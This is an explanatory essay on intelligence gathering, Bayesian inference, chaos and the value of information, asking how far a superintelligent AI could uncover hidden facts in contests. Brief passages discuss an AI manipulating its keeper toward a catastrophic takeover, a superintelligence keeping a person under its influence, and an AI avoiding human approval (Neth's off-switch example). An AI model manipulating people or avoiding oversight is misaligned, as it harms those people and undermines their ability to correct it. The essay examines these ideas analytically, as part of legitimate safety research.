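# How far intelligence gathering and inference can reduce hidden information

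## Which kinds of uncertainty can be reduced?

Hidden information is a fact relevant to a decision that the decision maker does not know but another party knows or controls. The outcome of most contests depends on it to some degree. A poker player cannot see the other hands, and a general does not know where the enemy keeps its reserves. States and companies spend heavily to uncover such facts, despite their opponents' own costly efforts to hide them. AI systems that reason much better than people would make both efforts more important, since a good enough reasoner might infer from small pieces of evidence what an opponent has carefully hidden.

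During the Cold War, American planners wanted to know how many nuclear missiles the Soviet Union had, where they were, how far they could travel and how accurate they were. Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, recalls these questions in *Risks and Riddles*, an article in Smithsonian magazine. Washington spent billions of dollars on satellites and other collection systems to answer such questions. Satellite photographs could not show whether Soviet leaders would back down in a crisis, which the planners also needed to know.

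A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human at almost every kind of thinking, would come close to choosing the outcome of such a contest if it could see through every concealment and foresee every response. If some of the questions had no answer that anyone could obtain in time, it would have to gamble like everyone else, though perhaps at better odds. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson explain why this matters in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop. Skill at many tasks depends on predicting the results of each possible choice. A superintelligent opponent would therefore gain little where humans already predict about as well as anything could, but humans would be at a serious disadvantage in a struggle for control if their predictions fell far short of that limit.

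### Probability as a state of knowledge

Suppose an analyst puts the probability that a desert shelter holds a missile at 20 per cent. The missile is either there or not, and chance plays no part. An officer who had looked inside would put the probability at 0 or 100 per cent. On this reading, a probability describes what someone knows, and evidence changes it according to Bayes' rule.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a shelter has a 20 per cent chance of holding a missile, which is odds of 1 to 4. Heavy trucks visit a loaded shelter on 60 nights in 100 and an empty one on 10 nights in 100. If trucks arrive tonight, the likelihood ratio is 60 to 10, or 6, so the odds become 6 to 4, a probability of 60 per cent. Counting gives the same result. Among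 100 such shelters, trucks would visit 12 of the 20 loaded ones and 8 of the 80 empty ones, so 12 of the 20 visited shelters would hold a missile.

A superintelligence given the same three numbers would also arrive at 60 per cent. It could do better only by noticing evidence that others overlook, or by better estimating how often trucks visit each kind of shelter. The starting figure, called the prior, depends more on judgement. In *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, Albrecht and Phillips (2012) describe a scientist's first preference among theories as a personal choice, and say that science aims for data good enough that this choice no longer matters.

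Information theory measures missing information in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a single missile is in one of 32 identical shelters, five such questions will find it, because each answer rules out half of the remaining shelters. Entropy is the average number of bits still missing. For possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formula is H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …). Entropy is lower when the odds are uneven, because the answer is easier to predict. For a shelter with a 20 per cent chance of holding a missile, it is 0.72 bits.

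The arrival of the trucks raises that entropy to 0.97 bits, so a single piece of evidence can leave an observer less sure. On average, though, observation never increases entropy. On the four nights in five when no trucks come, the probability of a missile falls to 10 per cent and the entropy to 0.47 bits. Averaged over both results, a night's watch reduces the entropy by about 0.15 bits, to 0.57.

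### One observer's chance is another's ignorance

Uncertainty is reducible if some observation the agent could obtain would lessen it. Engineers and statisticians also call this epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty is irreducible if no observation the agent could obtain in time would lessen it, and when it comes from chance it is usually called aleatory. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) make these labels depend on the person building the model. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not.

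To a bystander, the result of a coin toss is one full bit of uncertainty. Yet a tossed coin obeys Newton's laws, and its apparent randomness comes from small differences in how the thumb sends it off. Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, had 48 people toss coins 350,757 times to test a prediction from physics that a slight wobble favours the side facing up at the start. The coins landed on that side 50.8 per cent of the time, so seeing the coin on the thumb reduces the uncertainty by less than a five-thousandth of a bit. Knowing the tosser can help more, since one person's coins landed as they started in 60 per cent of 2,800 tosses. *FAQBism* (2018), a defence of the view that even the probabilities of quantum physics are an agent's beliefs, points out that a high-speed camera and a good enough program could call almost any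 toss from the first fractions of a second of flight.

A camera can help predict a coin toss once the coin is in the air, but it is of little use before the thumb moves. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that the human nervous system times its signals to within about a thousandth of a second. For a briskly tossed coin, that timing error changes the rotation by roughly half a turn, which is enough to decide between heads and tails. They attribute the error to the random motion of molecules in the fluid around nerve cells, and argue that this motion is quantum in origin, so nothing could predict it. They offer this as a plausibility argument, using a much simplified coin. Their larger thesis, that every successful use of probability goes back to quantum events, is harder to establish. Even if it is wrong, the timing error can't be predicted in practice, because nobody has a way to read it before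 the nerve fires.

Measuring the motion of a roulette ball and wheel can reduce uncertainty about where the ball will land. Gamblers have made money this way, since casinos traditionally accept bets for a while after the ball is in motion. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used a spinning wheel to illustrate how tiny differences in the first push decide the result, and he assumed that nobody could measure them. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set about predicting the ball's path, and in 1977 and 1978 a group of physicists took a computer hidden in a shoe into Las Vegas casinos. Small and Tse (2012) recount this history in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*. They modelled the ball and wheel and found that timing their rotations was enough to turn an expected loss of 2.7 per cent per bet into an expected gain of at least 18 per cent.

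Machine learning researchers have lately argued over the same point, because their field often treats "epistemic" and "reducible" as synonyms. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a hidden fact with two possible values leaves no trace in the data a system learns from. One bit of uncertainty remains however large the sample grows, but a single observation from elsewhere reveals the fact. The desert shelters could be such a case. If a decoy and a real missile look the same from above, more satellite photographs won't help the analyst tell them apart, but an agent who gets inside can. On this argument, whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on the available means of gathering data. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reaches a similar position and distinguishes between adding computation, data, and model capacity. This distinction is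 useful for thinking about a superintelligence, which would have abundant computation but not necessarily a way to see inside the shelters.

An agent in a contest must decide by a certain date with the instruments it can get into position, so some uncertainty is irreducible for that agent even if complete knowledge would remove it. This is why the definition of irreducible uncertainty above includes the words "open to the agent in time". *Aleatoric uncertainty is a skill issue* takes the bolder view that irreducible uncertainty is mostly an excuse. It argues that dice, turbulence and heat all follow deterministic laws, that an observer with complete knowledge would find nothing random in them, and that only quantum events might be an exception. This is defensible as physics, but it helps the agent very little.

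### Secrets, puzzles and mysteries

Intelligence analysts draw a similar distinction between secrets and mysteries. Joseph Nye, who had chaired the National Intelligence Council, explained it to a commission on the US intelligence agencies in *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (1996). A secret is something one can steal, such as the size of the warhead on the Soviet SS-20 missile. A mystery can't be solved by stealing, because the people one would steal from don't know the answer either. For example, even Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, did not know whether he would still be in power a year later. Nye thought that mysteries made up a larger share of the questions that mattered to governments after the Cold War, and warned that an agency that prefers to steal secrets might neglect them.

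Treverton distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. A puzzle has an answer, even if nobody on one's own side can find it, and the missing information would solve it. A mystery has no definite answer yet, because the answer depends on future interactions among many factors. His examples do not fit these definitions neatly. He calls the plan behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 a mystery until the hijackers boarded their aircraft, because the clues were buried under too many other threats. By Nye's test, much of that plan was a secret, because the men who made it knew it. Treverton also suggests that analysts misjudged Iraq's weapons because they treated the question as a technical puzzle, and that asking whom Saddam Hussein feared might have led them to suspect he was boasting of weapons he did not have. But that question presumably had an answer too, which Saddam knew.

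The word "mystery" covers at least two difficulties. Some answers exist but are buried among irrelevant reports, and others do not exist yet. A much more capable reasoner could help with the first difficulty, because sifting reports takes attention, which computing power can supply, but it could not retrieve an answer that nobody has.

### Four classes of uncertainty

A finer sorting avoids the trouble. It asks where the answer is now, if it is anywhere.

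| Class | Examples | Where the answer is now | What would reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded facts | The size of a warhead; a plan already settled | In a file, a machine or somebody's memory | Theft, a leak, or inference from traces |
| Unrecorded physical facts | How much oil a field holds; the speed of a roulette ball | In the physical world, unmeasured | A sensor in the right place |
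| Open choices | How a leader will act in a crisis that has not begun; a throw in rock-paper-scissors | Nowhere yet | Knowledge of the chooser's habits and motives, up to a point |
| Chaotic futures | The weather a month from now; the path of a pinball | Spread over details too fine to measure | Finer measurement, for a short while |

Most questions that matter involve more than one of these kinds of uncertainty. Whether a president will be in office next year depends on plots that the plotters already know about, the state of the president's arteries, votes that people have not yet decided how to cast, and accidents. A superintelligence might learn everything about the plots and the arteries and still face a wide range of possible outcomes.

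Uncertainty can also move from one class to another over time, and a fast enough observer can take advantage of the change. *High-speed Human / Robot Hand Interaction System* (Katsuki, Yamakawa and Ishikawa, 2015) describes a robot that wins every game of rock-paper-scissors against a human by watching the hand, without modelling the opponent. A camera system checks the hand's shape every 2 milliseconds. The person takes about 60 milliseconds to form the gesture, while the robot hand starts to move about 30 milliseconds after the person does and finishes within another 30, too quickly for the eye to notice the delay. The robot would beat even a player who randomises well and so has no habits to study, because the choice becomes observable once the fingers start to move. This works only if the robot is allowed to watch and to respond after the human has begun.

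### The price of one more bounce

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, which makes the system hard to predict far ahead. Heninger analysed a simplified pinball machine as an example for AI Impacts in March 2023. Three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius, stand in a triangle with gaps of 5 centimetres between them. There is no friction or slope, and the ball bounces perfectly. The task is to predict the ball's path from disk to disk.

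Suppose the ball's path is off to one side by a small distance d. The ball then hits a disk of radius R at a slightly different point, where the angle of the surface differs by at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the ball leaves in a direction that is wrong by at least 2d/R. By the time it crosses a gap of length L to the next disk, the sideways error has grown to at least (2L/R) × d. If L is 5 centimetres and R is 2 centimetres, that is 5d. Each bounce multiplies the error by at least five, so after n bounces it is at least 5ⁿ times the initial error.

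An atom is about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across. If an error of that size grows fivefold at each bounce, after twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres, which is more than the radius of a disk. An observer who knew the ball's starting position to within the width of one atom therefore could not predict whether it would hit the next disk after twelve bounces.

To predict each additional bounce, the observer must know the starting position five times more precisely, which takes another 2.3 bits. Precision of a tenth of a millimetre is enough to predict about three bounces, a thousandth of a millimetre about six, and a millionth of a millimetre about ten. Better reasoning does not reduce the precision needed, because the geometry is already simple enough to do with a ruler and compass.

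Heninger treats the width of an atom as a fundamental limit on measuring the ball's position, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the rule in quantum physics that the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less exactly its speed can be. That limit is too strict for something as heavy as a steel ball. Albrecht and Phillips estimate the unavoidable quantum uncertainty in a billiard ball's position at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, some two million times smaller than an atom. With that figure, the pinball becomes unpredictable after about twenty-one bounces instead of twelve. A two-million-fold improvement in measurement, far beyond any instrument, therefore gains the forecaster only nine bounces. On a real billiard table, the balls are further apart in proportion to their size, so the error grows about seventyfold per collision, and Albrecht and Phillips estimate that quantum uncertainty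 makes the outcome unpredictable after eight collisions.

### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

Heninger and Johnson (2023) draw a general argument from cases like this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They define a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability and computing power, limited only by the laws of physics. They argue against the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 picture of an intellect that knows every force and the position of every thing, and so has no uncertainty about the past or future. Such an intellect would need exact knowledge, but a real one has only approximate knowledge, because instruments have finite precision, theories hold only in the range where someone has tested them, and heat and quantum effects add noise. Approximate knowledge is good enough for most engineering. In a chaotic system, however, errors grow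 exponentially until they ruin the forecast, so greater precision extends the forecast only logarithmically. Heninger and Johnson conclude that some skills have a low ceiling that no amount of intelligence can raise. Their standard example is weather forecasting, which they say stops being useful after about ten days, when averages from climate records predict better.

The statistics of a chaotic process are often predictable even when its particular course is not. A casino, for example, can predict its monthly takings without being able to predict the next number. In some systems even the statistics are unpredictable, because they drift or depend on how the process began.

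The human brain is the most important case for contests. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, typically on a time scale of less than a second, according to AI Impacts. If this chaos extends to behaviour, even the most exact physically possible copy of a person's brain would stop matching the original about a second after copying, and an AI could not find the words that will sway someone by testing them on a simulation. Heninger and Johnson themselves call the question of whether it extends that far partly unsolved. The same neurons behave non-chaotically in other conditions, recordings from whole brains rarely allow anyone to tell chaos from noise, and people predict each other well enough every day to coordinate work such as running a railway. Manipulation also does not require a simulation, since salesmen and cult leaders do it with rules of thumb.

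When the pinball calculation appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong as *You can't predict a game of pinball*, a long comment accepted the mathematics but rejected Heninger's inference that someone who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that performs consistently well. Heninger himself describes how professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it up a chosen ramp, and keep it out of the region where its motion is chaotic. They score very highly without forecasting twelve bounces. A later reviewer of the post cites a claim that the best players can go for days without losing a ball, until fatigue stops them.

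The comment also argues that a system easily thrown off course by small errors can be steered by small pushes, provided they come at the right moment. Engineers use fast, fairly simple controllers to hold the violently unstable plasma in a fusion reactor in place. Speed of reaction, quality of prediction and strength of intervention can substitute for one another, so an agent that checks and corrects often enough doesn't need a long-range forecast. When steering fails, an agent can still prepare. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* observes that people cope with the weather largely by being ready for whatever comes.

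The critics have the stronger case on the general claim, because a limit on prediction does not by itself limit what an agent can achieve. AI Impacts concedes much of this, accepting that people can sometimes control chaos or engineer it out of a system, and that fewer systems will prove truly unpredictable than are chaotic. The argument does rule out plans that run unattended through a long chain of delicate steps, since no intelligence could compute such a chain in advance. AI Impacts gives the example of an AI that says one sentence to its keeper, which changes the keeper's tone of voice to the next person, and so on through events no human could follow, until machines exist that can kill everyone.

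Steering requires continued contact. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust the inputs daily. In a contest, the opponent is steering too. Another commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay points out that rivals who react faster can cancel a small nudge before it grows, and can base their decisions on random numbers that the would-be controller cannot influence. Opponents can also break contact. The same discussion suggests that if a moderately superintelligent system needed repeated interventions to keep a person under its influence, a retreat in the countryside would be enough to clear that person's mind.

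## How much is hidden information worth?

Satellites and spies cost money, reconnaissance puts lives at risk, and stopping to investigate gives the opponent time to act. An agent can use decision theory to estimate what a hidden fact is worth before learning it. The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from observing something before deciding, and the agent should give up no more than that to observe it.

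### The price of a hidden reserve

A commander can move against an opponent or wait. Moving yields +100 if the opponent has no hidden reserve and −900 if it has one. Waiting yields 0. The commander puts the chance of a reserve at 20 per cent, so moving without further information yields 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900 = −100 on average. The commander therefore waits and gets 0.

Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, proposed in 1966 that people in this position imagine a clairvoyant who sells true answers. Here the clairvoyant would report no reserve 80 times in 100, and the commander would move and gain 100. The other 20 times, the commander would wait and gain nothing. The commander would gain 80 on average, compared with 0 without the answer, so perfect information about the reserve is worth 80.

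Raiffa (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, a book written with Robert Schlaifer, gives the general formulas. Let θ be the hidden fact, a an action, u(a, θ) the resulting payoff, and E the average over all the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. Then

Value of perfect information = E[maxₐ u(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)].

In the first term the agent learns the fact and then picks the best action for it. In the second the agent must pick a single action to cover every case. For an imperfect source that gives a signal z, the formula is

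Value of imperfect information = Σ P(z) maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | z] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)],

where the sum runs over all the signals the source might give. Subtracting the expected cost of the observation leaves its net gain. This requires a common unit for costs and payoffs, which need not be money. Raiffa's example is the director of a clinic who counts patients cured, both when choosing between two drugs and when working out what a trial of the new one would cost.

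Real sources make mistakes. Suppose a sensor gives an alarm for 90 per cent of reserves, and a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is no reserve. The commander moves only if there is no alarm. In 100 situations, the commander moves safely in 72 of the 80 without a reserve and runs into 2 of the 20 reserves. The average payoff is 0.72 × 100 − 0.02 × 900 = 54, so the sensor is worth 54.

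The sensor is worth 26 less than perfect information, 18 because of missed reserves and 8 because of false alarms. Raiffa shows that further information is never worth more than the loss that wrong choices still cause. A superintelligence that could see every reserve would therefore be worth at most 26 more to a commander who already had this sensor. This limit applies only to a fixed list of actions. A cleverer adviser might also think of a third course, such as a feint to draw the reserve out, and the formulas don't include the value of adding such an option.

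### Information that cannot change the decision

If the sensor detected only 60 per cent of reserves, it would be worth nothing. The commander would still move safely 72 times in 100 but would now run into reserves 8 times, and 8 losses of 900 cancel 72 gains of 100. With a worse sensor, moving would lose on average even when there was no alarm, so the commander would always wait.

Moving is worthwhile only if the chance of a reserve is below 10 per cent, because at 10 per cent nine gains of 100 balance one loss of 900. If the 60 per cent sensor gives no alarm, the chance falls from 20 per cent to exactly 10. The likelihoods and starting odds are the same as for the trucks at the desert shelter, where a night's watch removed 0.15 bits of uncertainty on average. The same reduction is worth nothing to this commander, because neither sensor result makes moving better than staying.

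Perfect information is also worth most when moving and waiting look equally good, which is not necessarily when the commander is most uncertain. If the chance of a reserve were 50 per cent, the commander would lack a full bit, but perfect information would be worth only 50, because it would allow a move in half the cases. If the chance were 10 per cent, the commander would lack less than half a bit, but perfect information would be worth 90.

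Howard (1983), in *Readings on Decision Analysis*, works through a case in which a regulator can ban, restrict or permit a useful chemical that may cause cancer. On present evidence, restriction is best, at an expected cost of $2.2 million. Knowing the true level of human exposure would be worth $0.4 million, because the regulator would ban the chemical if exposure turned out to be high. But a fallible test of exposure is worth nothing, because it makes enough errors that the regulator would restrict the chemical whatever the result.

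American intelligence officers applied the same reasoning to nuclear war. Oldham's *A Value for Information*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes a computer war game in which the planner must aim US weapons using an estimate that is wrong by a chosen amount. Comparing the damage to the United States with the damage when the estimate is correct shows how much extra damage the error causes. Oldham proposed putting a dollar value on correcting the error by working out the cost of enough extra weapons to reduce the damage by the same amount.

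With the forces expected for 1970, the game showed no benefit from locating Soviet missile sites to within less than about 1,500 feet, whichever side struck first. Oldham then assumed US warheads with a tenth of the explosive yield and five times the accuracy, and Soviet sites five times as hard to destroy. Under these extreme conditions, more precise location data remained useful until the error fell to about 300 feet. The game held both sides' forces fixed, so it left out any response the Soviet Union might have made to learning that its sites were known.

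### Higher stakes demand better sources

Suppose running into the reserve meant a loss of 9,900 instead of 900. Moving now would be worthwhile only if the chance of a reserve were below 1 per cent. A sensor with 10 per cent false alarms would have to catch over 96 per cent of reserves to be useful. In general, a sensor with that false-alarm rate is useful only if the share of reserves it misses is below 360 divided by the loss. That limit is 40 per cent for a loss of 900 and less than four in 10,000 for a loss of a million.

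| Reserves caught | False alarms | Value if the loss is 900 | Value if the loss is 9,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 80 | 80 |
| 99% | 10% | 70 | 52 |
| 99% | 40% | 46 | 28 |
| 90% | 10% | 54 | 0 |
| 60% | 10% | 0 | 0 |

Perfect information is worth 80 in both cases, because the commander can always wait without losing anything. The higher loss makes every source that falls short of near certainty worthless, and near certainty is usually the hardest to get. The higher loss also widens the gap between an ordinary observer and a superior one. It puts a commander with the 90 per cent sensor 80 behind an agent who can see everything, up from 26.

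The table also shows that "better informed" can be ambiguous. With the lower loss, the sensor that catches 90 per cent of reserves with few false alarms is worth more than the one that catches 99 per cent with many, but with the higher loss the order reverses. In the early 1950s, the mathematician David Blackwell showed that one source is at least as good as another for every possible decision exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first, meaning that someone could produce its reports by adding random errors to the first's. For example, a clerk who miscopies one report in ten turns the 90 per cent sensor into one that nobody should prefer to the original, because it catches 82 per cent of reserves with 18 per cent false alarms.

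Blackwell's ordering does not rank the two rival sensors, because randomly miscopying the readings of either one cannot reproduce the other's. The same is true of many pairs of sources. An AI system that reads intercepted messages very well and satellite photographs badly might therefore be better informed than its rival for some decisions and worse informed for others.

### Why a little information can be worth nothing

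The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1984 that the first small amount of information is often worth nothing. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, explains why. If an agent has a limited number of sensible actions, each is best over a range of beliefs. A little evidence usually leaves the agent's belief within the same range, so the choice stays the same. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, point out that if the first small amount is worth nothing but a larger amount is worth something, then over some stretch each addition must be worth more than the one before.

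The commander's 60 per cent sensor shows how strong this effect can be. One such sensor is worth nothing, but two are worth 36 if their errors are independent, because the chance of a reserve falls below 5 per cent when neither gives an alarm. Three are worth 47 and four are worth 48, so the value rises steeply at first but barely increases after the third sensor. Someone who tested only one would wrongly conclude that the type was useless.

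Different kinds of evidence can combine in the same way. In Howard's chemical example, a fallible test of whether the substance causes cancer is worth $0.24 million on its own, and the exposure test is worth nothing on its own. Together they are worth $0.46 million. An agency that judged each test separately would reject the exposure test, even though it adds $0.22 million when combined with the cancer test.

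Radner and Stiglitz noted that their result depends on how one measures the quantity of information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far it moves beliefs on average, for example by the average fall in entropy, and assumes that the agent gets the most useful information possible for each quantity. Then the first small amount has some value whenever the agent has a real choice to make, and marginal returns never increase. If the agent instead gets the least useful information for each quantity, the first small amount is almost always worthless.

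In the commander's case, suppose an informant has a 21 per cent chance of learning the whole truth and otherwise learns nothing. On average, the informant removes about 0.15 bits of uncertainty, the same as one 60 per cent sensor. But the informant is worth about 17 and the sensor nothing, because only the full answer is enough to change the decision. An agent that is good at choosing what to observe can therefore benefit from very few bits.

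### Can free information do harm?

If information costs nothing, it seems that an agent should always take it. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, states the theorem as an inequality. With E for each possible result of an observation and p(E) for its probability,

Σ p(E) maxₐ EU(a | E) ≥ maxₐ EU(a),

where EU is expected utility, the average payoff of an action on the agent's own scale of how good each outcome is. In other words, the value of imperfect information is never negative. After any result, the agent could still take the action it would have taken without looking, so the best action after each result is at least as good as that one. Averaging over the results preserves the inequality.

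The statistician Leonard Savage had already made the argument in words: "the person is free to ignore the observation." Wheeler quotes this remark in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* and traces the idea back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Torsell (2024) finds another early version in a 1931 paper by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson, discussed in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

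Good's theorem requires an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Learning must not change the agent's options or preferences, and the observation must not change the hidden fact. A patrol that goes looking for the reserve may break this last condition, since an enemy who spots the patrol may bring up a reserve that was not there before. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false".

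Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes can have reason to refuse free information. One such agent values a gamble by starting from its worst result and then adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the chance of doing at least that well. Suppose this agent is offered a free sensor that catches 85 per cent of reserves with 10 per cent false alarms. If there is no alarm, the agent will value moving at about 22 and move. Before using the sensor, though, it values this plan at about −1, because the plan carries a 3 per cent chance of disaster. Without the sensor it would wait and get 0, so it turns the sensor down. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility values the same sensor at 45.

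Agents with imprecise beliefs can have a similar problem. Wheeler would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 if Germany won the next football World Cup, but would not sell such a ticket for less than 90. Wheeler's probability is in effect a range from 10 to 90 per cent. Suppose an agent is this unsure of some claim, and a fair coin lands out of sight. A witness reveals only whether the coin matches the claim, where heads matches a true claim and tails a false one. Either answer widens the agent's probability of heads from 50 per cent to the range from 10 to 90. If the agent bets only when every probability in its range favours the bet, it will now refuse a slightly favourable bet on heads that it would have accepted before. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not hold for imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing decision rules.

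A designer could avoid both problems by building an AI system that has precise beliefs and maximises expected utility. It is harder to make the system certain that it will update correctly. Neth points out that updating exactly by Bayes' rule is, in general, at least as hard as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route, so even a powerful system will probably only approximate it. Any chance of updating wrongly, however small, creates some situation in which the agent should refuse free information. But such situations are presumably uncommon for an agent that rarely makes mistakes, and Good's theorem remains a sound guide.

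The theorem also assumes that the agent can decide for itself how to act on what it hears. Neth imagines an AI assistant considering an expensive hotel for its user. The user's payoff from staying there is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking yields 40 on average. Asking and then obeying the answer yields 40.5, because the user refuses when the payoff would be negative. If the user's answer is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, asking and obeying yields less than 40. If the assistant could overrule the answer, it would lose nothing by hearing it. Neth worries that an AI system that has to obey the answer might therefore avoid seeking human approval, even if it values learning.

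### When an opponent knows what one knows

A contest adds another difficulty, because the other side can respond to what it believes an agent knows. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, more information still cannot hurt the player who gets it. In *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) credit the economist Marcin Pęski with the exact conditions under which one arrangement of who knows what is at least as good for a player as another in every finite zero-sum game, and they extend his result to a much wider class of games. As with Blackwell's ordering, many pairs of arrangements remain unranked.

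Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022) warn in *Zero-Sum Games Involving Teams Against Teams* that Savage's remark about ignoring the observation does not prove that extra information cannot hurt a player, since the opponent may change its play. The player is protected because, in a zero-sum game that has an equilibrium, each side has a strategy, often a randomised one, that secures a certain average result whatever the other side does. A better-informed player can still use its old strategy, which guarantees the same result however the opponent reacts.

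Other games offer no such protection. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2015) discusses a market with two competing firms. Suppose the price equals 12 minus the firms' total output and production costs nothing. If each firm chooses its output without seeing the other's, both produce 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output, because a firm that produces q against a rival's 4 earns q × (8 − q), which is highest when q is 4.

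If one firm instead chooses first and the other observes its choice, the follower's best reply to an output of x is (12 − x)/2. The leader knows this and produces 6, so the follower produces 3 and the price falls to 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9. Observing the leader's output gave the follower true and relevant information at no cost, but left it with 7 less than it earned when both firms chose simultaneously.

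The follower would like to announce that it will produce 4 regardless of what it sees. If the leader believed this, it would produce 4 as well, and both would earn 16. But once the leader has produced 6, sticking to 4 would push the price down to 2 and earn the follower 8 instead of 9. The leader therefore has no reason to believe the announcement.

The damage comes from the leader's knowledge that the follower is watching. If the follower watched in secret, the leader would still produce 4, and the follower would earn 16 and could also take advantage of any mistake the leader made. Governments have a similar reason to hide what their spies have learned. If no opponent knows or suspects that someone has a piece of information, opponents behave as they would have anyway, so the holder is in the same position as a lone decision maker and Good's theorem applies.

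A player can also lose a partner's cooperation by becoming better informed. Wheeler describes a game by the economist Martin Osborne in which the first player can either cooperate or play safe. While the second player does not know which of two situations they are in, her best choice also suits a cooperator, and each of them gets 2. If she learns the situation, she can get 3 by taking advantage of a cooperator, leaving him with nothing. The first player foresees this and plays safe, so the second player gets at most 1.5. If she could choose openly beforehand whether to be informed, she would do better to refuse.

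Information can even hurt everyone who receives it. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel describe a game in which two players guess in turn whether a card is red or black, and the second hears the first one's guess. If the guesses match, each player gets $2. If they differ, the correct player gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player names the opposite colour and each earns $3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each earns $2.

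Few real contests are purely zero-sum. Even states at war usually share an interest in avoiding some outcomes, such as a nuclear exchange. A state that could locate all of an enemy's missiles would be safer if the enemy did not know it, because an enemy that knew might fire early for fear of losing them. Similarly, people or other AI systems might avoid dealing with an AI system that had a reputation for uncovering every secret, or strike before it could act.

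The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that public information can also destroy insurance. Suppose two merchants each own a ship worth 100 and know that exactly one of the ships will sink, each equally likely. They can agree to share whatever survives, so that each is sure of 50. If a perfect forecast reveals which ship will sink before they sign, the owner of the safe ship has no reason to share. Before the forecast, each merchant therefore faces an even chance of 100 or nothing. If their satisfaction grows with the square root of their money, they value that gamble the same as a certain 25. The forecast lowers both merchants' expected satisfaction without saving either ship. Neither can avoid this loss by ignoring the forecast, because the other has heard it too.

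### The cost of waiting to learn

Gathering information takes time, and the opportunity to use it may pass. Suppose the commander's opening has a 10 per cent chance of disappearing each day. A perfect answer that arrives after t days is then worth 80 × 0.9ᵗ today, which is 58 for an answer in three days and 52 for one in four. The 90 per cent sensor is worth 54 if it reports now, so the commander should prefer it to a perfect answer in four days.

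Answers also go out of date. A Stanford dissertation on decision analysis, *Information Perishing and Replenishment*, studies how the value of information falls and recovers over time. Suppose the opponent has a 10 per cent chance of bringing up a reserve each day. A perfect report that no reserve is present would be worthless a day later, because the chance of a reserve would have risen to 10 per cent, the point at which moving is no longer worthwhile.

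If the commander could act within an hour of the observation, a perfect answer would still be worth about 76 of its original 80. Faster reasoning is therefore valuable even when it reaches the same conclusion as slower reasoning. But it shortens only the delay from analysis, and even a superintelligence may have to wait for the next photograph if a satellite passes over the site once a day.

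## How much can be inferred from data that already exist?

An agent that must wait a day for the next satellite photograph can use the time to study the data it already has. Old photographs, public records and everything people have written online take little effort to re-examine, and doing so does not alert an opponent. A better reasoner might find answers there that everyone else has missed. How often that would happen depends on how much of the answer the data contain and how much of that people have already extracted.

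### How weak clues add up

Identifying one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits of information, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. A clue that fits one person in N supplies log₂ N bits. Suppose an anonymous writer lives in a particular city of a million people (13 bits), has a known birthday (8.5 bits), is a woman (1 bit) and works in a trade that employs one person in 500 (9 bits). No single fact identifies her, but together they supply 31.5 bits and leave about three people. If she is also left-handed, as about one person in ten is, there is probably only one candidate.

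Bits add up this way only if the clues are independent. About one person in 57,000 lives in Reykjavik, and about one in 23,000 speaks Icelandic. If these clues were independent, only about six people in the world would fit both. The true number is over 100,000, because nearly everyone in Reykjavik speaks Icelandic.

Real clues are also unreliable, and Bayes' rule allows for this. Taking the logarithm of each likelihood ratio turns multiplication into addition, so an analyst can keep a running total for each candidate. The trucks at the desert shelter, with a likelihood ratio of 6, add 2.6 bits in favour of a missile. A clue that fits a candidate worse than it fits other people lowers that candidate's total, and a clue that an opponent has planted raises the wrong candidate's total.

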